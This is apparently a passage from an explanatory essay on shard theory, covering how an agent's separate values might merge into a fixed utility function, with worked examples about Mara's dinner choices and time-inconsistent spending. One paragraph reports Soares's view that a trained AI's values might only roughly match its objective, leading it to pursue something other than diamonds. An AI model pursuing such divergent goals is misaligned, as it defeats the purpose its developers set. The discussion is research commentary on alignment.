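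In Mara's case we can calculate how this force weakens. If her gate for food varies between g and 1, the most she would pay to swap a 4-point meal for an evening of company and back again is

4 − 4g points.

This is 2 points, or £20, with g at 0.5, and 0.2 points, or £2, with g at 0.95. The narrower the range, the less she gains by narrowing it further. If changing herself takes effort, she may reasonably stop while hunger still has a small influence. Turner makes the related point that his agent wouldn't spend much computation on becoming consistent in strange situations it never expects to meet.

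An agent may also act as though it had a fixed function without any merger. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which someone with changing tastes behaves like someone whose tastes never change, which can make them less vulnerable to exploitation. For illustration, suppose a person has £60 for three days, the utility of a day's spending is its logarithm, and the present day always counts twice as much as each later day. The best division is then in proportion to the weights. On the first day the weights are 2, 1 and 1, so the person spends £30. On the second day the weights are 2 and 1, so they spend £20 of the remaining £30 and leave £10 for the third. They would still spend £30 on the first day if they correctly predicted the second day's choice.

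Someone with permanent weights of 3, 2 and 1 would spend the same amounts. But if both people could commit on the first day to how they would divide the last £30, the person with changing tastes would choose £15 and £15, while the other would still choose £20 and £10. The fixed function therefore matches the spending of the person with changing tastes but wrongly predicts the division they would commit to.

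### Would every value survive?

The result of a merger may depend on when it happens. If Mara fixed her gates after breakfast, food would get a weight of 0.5 and she would always prefer her friend's house to the restaurant. If she fixed them before dinner, food would get a weight of 1 and she would always prefer the restaurant. Either set of weights stops the pump. Timing also matters in Turner's story, where only the shards active at the time take part in the handshake, so a value whose trigger is absent could lose its influence for good.

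Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that even the main value would survive. He predicts that the AI would fill the universe with something other than diamond, because he expects training to produce values that only roughly match its objective, and thinks the best outcome by those values would probably not contain real diamonds. In an exchange that followed *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Turner replies that a strong diamond shard would oppose any function that it expected to produce no diamonds. This is a good reply if the AI can predict what the function will lead to. Dai worries that it may not, because individual shards needn't be very intelligent and could agree to a bad function by mistake.

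The agent could also reach a fixed function by losing some of its values instead of reconciling them. Lawrence Chan's 2022 summary reports that shard theorists expect control to pass to the shards that can plan. In his example, a value for health steers someone away from a sweet shop, so the craving for sweets never becomes active and no reward strengthens it. Omar's detour around the sweets aisle could begin this process. However, an unrewarded craving may still persist, as the early values of Brown and Young's agents did.

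### Would there still be separate parts?

Ngo thinks that shard theorists are so eager to reject the picture of a rational maximiser that they neglect the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from shards. Another commenter said that the theory starts with simple rules, such as going to a diamond when one is near, and ends with shards that negotiate like agents, but explains little of what happens in between. Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap.

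In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo proposes that an agent's goals can behave like members of a coalition. They bargain with one another and with a further goal of making the whole system simpler and more unified. A single maximiser is the limiting case in which that further goal has unlimited bargaining power. Otherwise, old goals may keep some influence because they secured it earlier, as Ngo's childhood goals still affect what he does.

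He also argues that a fixed function might not stay useful. For example, a medieval believer's highest goal is for their soul to go to heaven. If they later conclude that there are no souls and no heaven, they can drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding suffering while alive. If they kept the original function, they would have to go on acting on elaborate hypotheses about what would be best if heaven existed.

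In later work, Ngo suggests that the members of a coalition could agree on a procedure instead of a utility function. For example, each could control one type of decision, or one could divide things into shares and the other choose between them. A procedure can deal with problems that nobody considered during the bargaining. One reader objected that two merging agents should want an agreement that neither could improve without making the other worse off. The reader argued that such agreements always amount to maximising a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, with coin tosses to settle some ties. This objection is strongest when the members know all the options and report their interests honestly. Ngo is concerned with members who could gain by lying, or by breaking the agreement once they see that they will lose from it.

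He admits that it is unclear what would make the members keep their promises. He tentatively answers that an agent who breaks its past self's commitments gives its future self no reason to keep the ones it makes now. For example, if Mara ignores Sunday's resolution on Monday morning, she can't expect to still be keeping Monday's resolution that evening.

Even an agent that has completely merged its values could keep separate parts. Turner has described utility as something that governs trade-offs, for instance between eating ice cream and producing diamonds, rather than a quantity that the agent tries to maximise everywhere. If so, separately activated values could still produce most of an agent's choices, and the agreed weights would matter only when those values conflicted. Suppose Mara has agreed on fixed weights for Saturday evenings, and someone gives her five seconds to choose between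 the restaurant and her friend's house. If she now computes her preferences from a single stored function, hunger should not affect her choice. If separate parts still produce her preferences and she needs time to correct for their activation, hunger should make her more likely to choose the restaurant.
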